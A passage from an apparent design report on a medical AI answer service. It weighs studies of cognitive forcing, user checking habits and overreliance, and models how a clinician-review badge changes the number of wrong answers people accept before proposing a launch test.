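| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Per 100 questions, forcing prevented people from following about four wrong suggestions and made them miss about four right ones, which is a good trade on a health site.

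The trade-off assumes that cognitive forcing works, but later attempts have often failed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people judged AI-written drafts, some of them based on faulty plans. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to imagine a key step failing, and some had to do both. None of these groups accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who had no such prompt. People given the assumptions prompt had the highest raw accuracy but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, so recommending that prompt would be rash.

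*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made such bias worse. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), earlier work shows that forcing and similar measures reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance.

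Buçinca and colleagues were also concerned that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, though their evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, only those people became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. But both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

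Forcing also takes time. If people read a million answers a year, a 30-second wait before each one adds more than 8,000 hours. Many readers would probably go elsewhere. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects consumers to abandon systems that demand mental effort, while professionals in high-stakes fields may be more willing to accept it.

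The service's reviewers may therefore be better candidates for forcing than its users. There are few of them, checking is their job, and an error they miss reaches every reader. They can also be misled by AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

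Dr Khan could write down the ranges she expects before she sees the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing has often failed, so the service should test whether this helps. It could put answers with known errors into the review queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove every planted answer before publication.

### Who checks

People may take an invitation to check an answer as an admission that it is unreliable. Pyae proposes treating checking as a routine, like proofreading, that is compatible with trust. On this view, designers should support the checking people already do rather than try to build so much trust that people stop checking. In Pyae's survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. People who trusted chatbots more were about as likely to say this as people who trusted them less (r = 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship).

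The survey's respondents were mostly students, and its data were self-reported. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) instead recorded which web pages 199 people visited while answering six factual questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. Excluding visits to other AI tools, 82 people looked at outside websites for every question and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no measurable effect on whether people checked it.

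Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources, which conflicts with Pyae's result. Records of behaviour are better evidence than self-reports. But the study measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and caught mistakes. It seems too early to say that trust and checking are unrelated.

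Checking also helped less than one might hope. Visiting ordinary websites had no measurable link with accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so they may have been more capable users to begin with.

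Even if we treat checking as routine, it is sensible for the service to show the supporting passage with every answer, whether or not a clinician has reviewed it. This saves time for people who always check and puts the evidence in front of people who never open another page. The service should also keep its tone plain, because Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and used emojis.

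### When people should stop checking

Even with all these decisions in place, any badge probably invites people to stop checking. A badge lowers p, the chance that the answer is wrong, so fewer checks seem worth the time. Several economics students who used podcasts checked by their tutor left the fact-checking to the tutor.

A badge is sometimes meant to relieve people of checks they can't do well. Shekar and colleagues' results suggest that judging medical answers is one of those checks. Checking also takes time. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that every reader of a scientific paper has to repeat the work of verifying it, so even small savings add up. If 5,000 patients each spend five minutes checking the liver answer, they spend more than 400 hours in total, whereas Dr Khan might check it better in 15 minutes.

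Whether a badge backed by strict review reduces the number of wrong answers people accept depends on the reader. Suppose 20% of the AI's answers are wrong before review, and 9.5% of the badged ones are wrong after a strict review. A layperson accepts 90% of wrong answers without a badge and all of them with one. A pharmacist accepts 30% without a badge but 80% with one, because the badge makes them check less carefully. The share of answers that are both wrong and accepted then falls from 18% to 9.5% for the layperson but rises from 6% to 7.6% for the pharmacist.

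| Wrong answers accepted per 100 read | No review, no badge | Review and badge |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 18 | 9.5 |
| Pharmacist | 6 | 7.6 |

The layperson is much better off with the badge, even though they have stopped checking altogether. The pharmacist is slightly worse off, so the objection holds for people who can check well. It would hold for everyone if the review weakened.

### A test before launch

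Real users may behave like neither of these two readers, so the service should test the badge before launch. A suitable test would have these features:

- The service randomly assigns people to see answers with the badge, with the supporting passage, with both or with neither. This separates the effect of the badge from that of the evidence.
- Everyone sees right and wrong answers, and people in the badge groups see the badge on some of the wrong ones. These should contain errors that clinicians missed in a trial review, since those are the errors that badged answers will have.
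- Several right answers come first, so that people have time to become comfortable. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones.
- Participants decide what an invented patient should do, such as wait, book an appointment or call an ambulance.
- The service records whether people think an answer needs checking, whether they look for evidence, whether they find the error and what they finally choose.

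The user's final choice matters because good answers don't guarantee good decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. The AI models, which are now old, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Trust ratings also can't replace measures of what people decide. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that features of a task can change people's reliance without changing the trust they report.

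The test needs enough wrong answers to detect a harmful rise in how often people accept them. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, the service needs about 390 people per group if each person judges one wrong answer.

The service should then repeat the test after people have used the badge for several weeks, because they may stop reading the details once the badge is familiar. It can't give wrong medical advice to real patients, so the planted errors should appear only in practice cases, and the service should give the right answers after each session.

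Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong before review, and people accept half of the wrong answers when there is no badge. That makes 10 accepted errors per 100 answers. When wrong answers carry the badge, people accept 55% of them in the first week and 70% by the sixth. At 55%, review and badge together reduce accepted errors as long as fewer than about 18% of checked answers are wrong (10 ÷ 0.55). At 70%, the limit is about 14%. The service should use the sixth-week limit for its audits and, if more than 14% of checked answers are wrong, take the badges down until its reviews improve.
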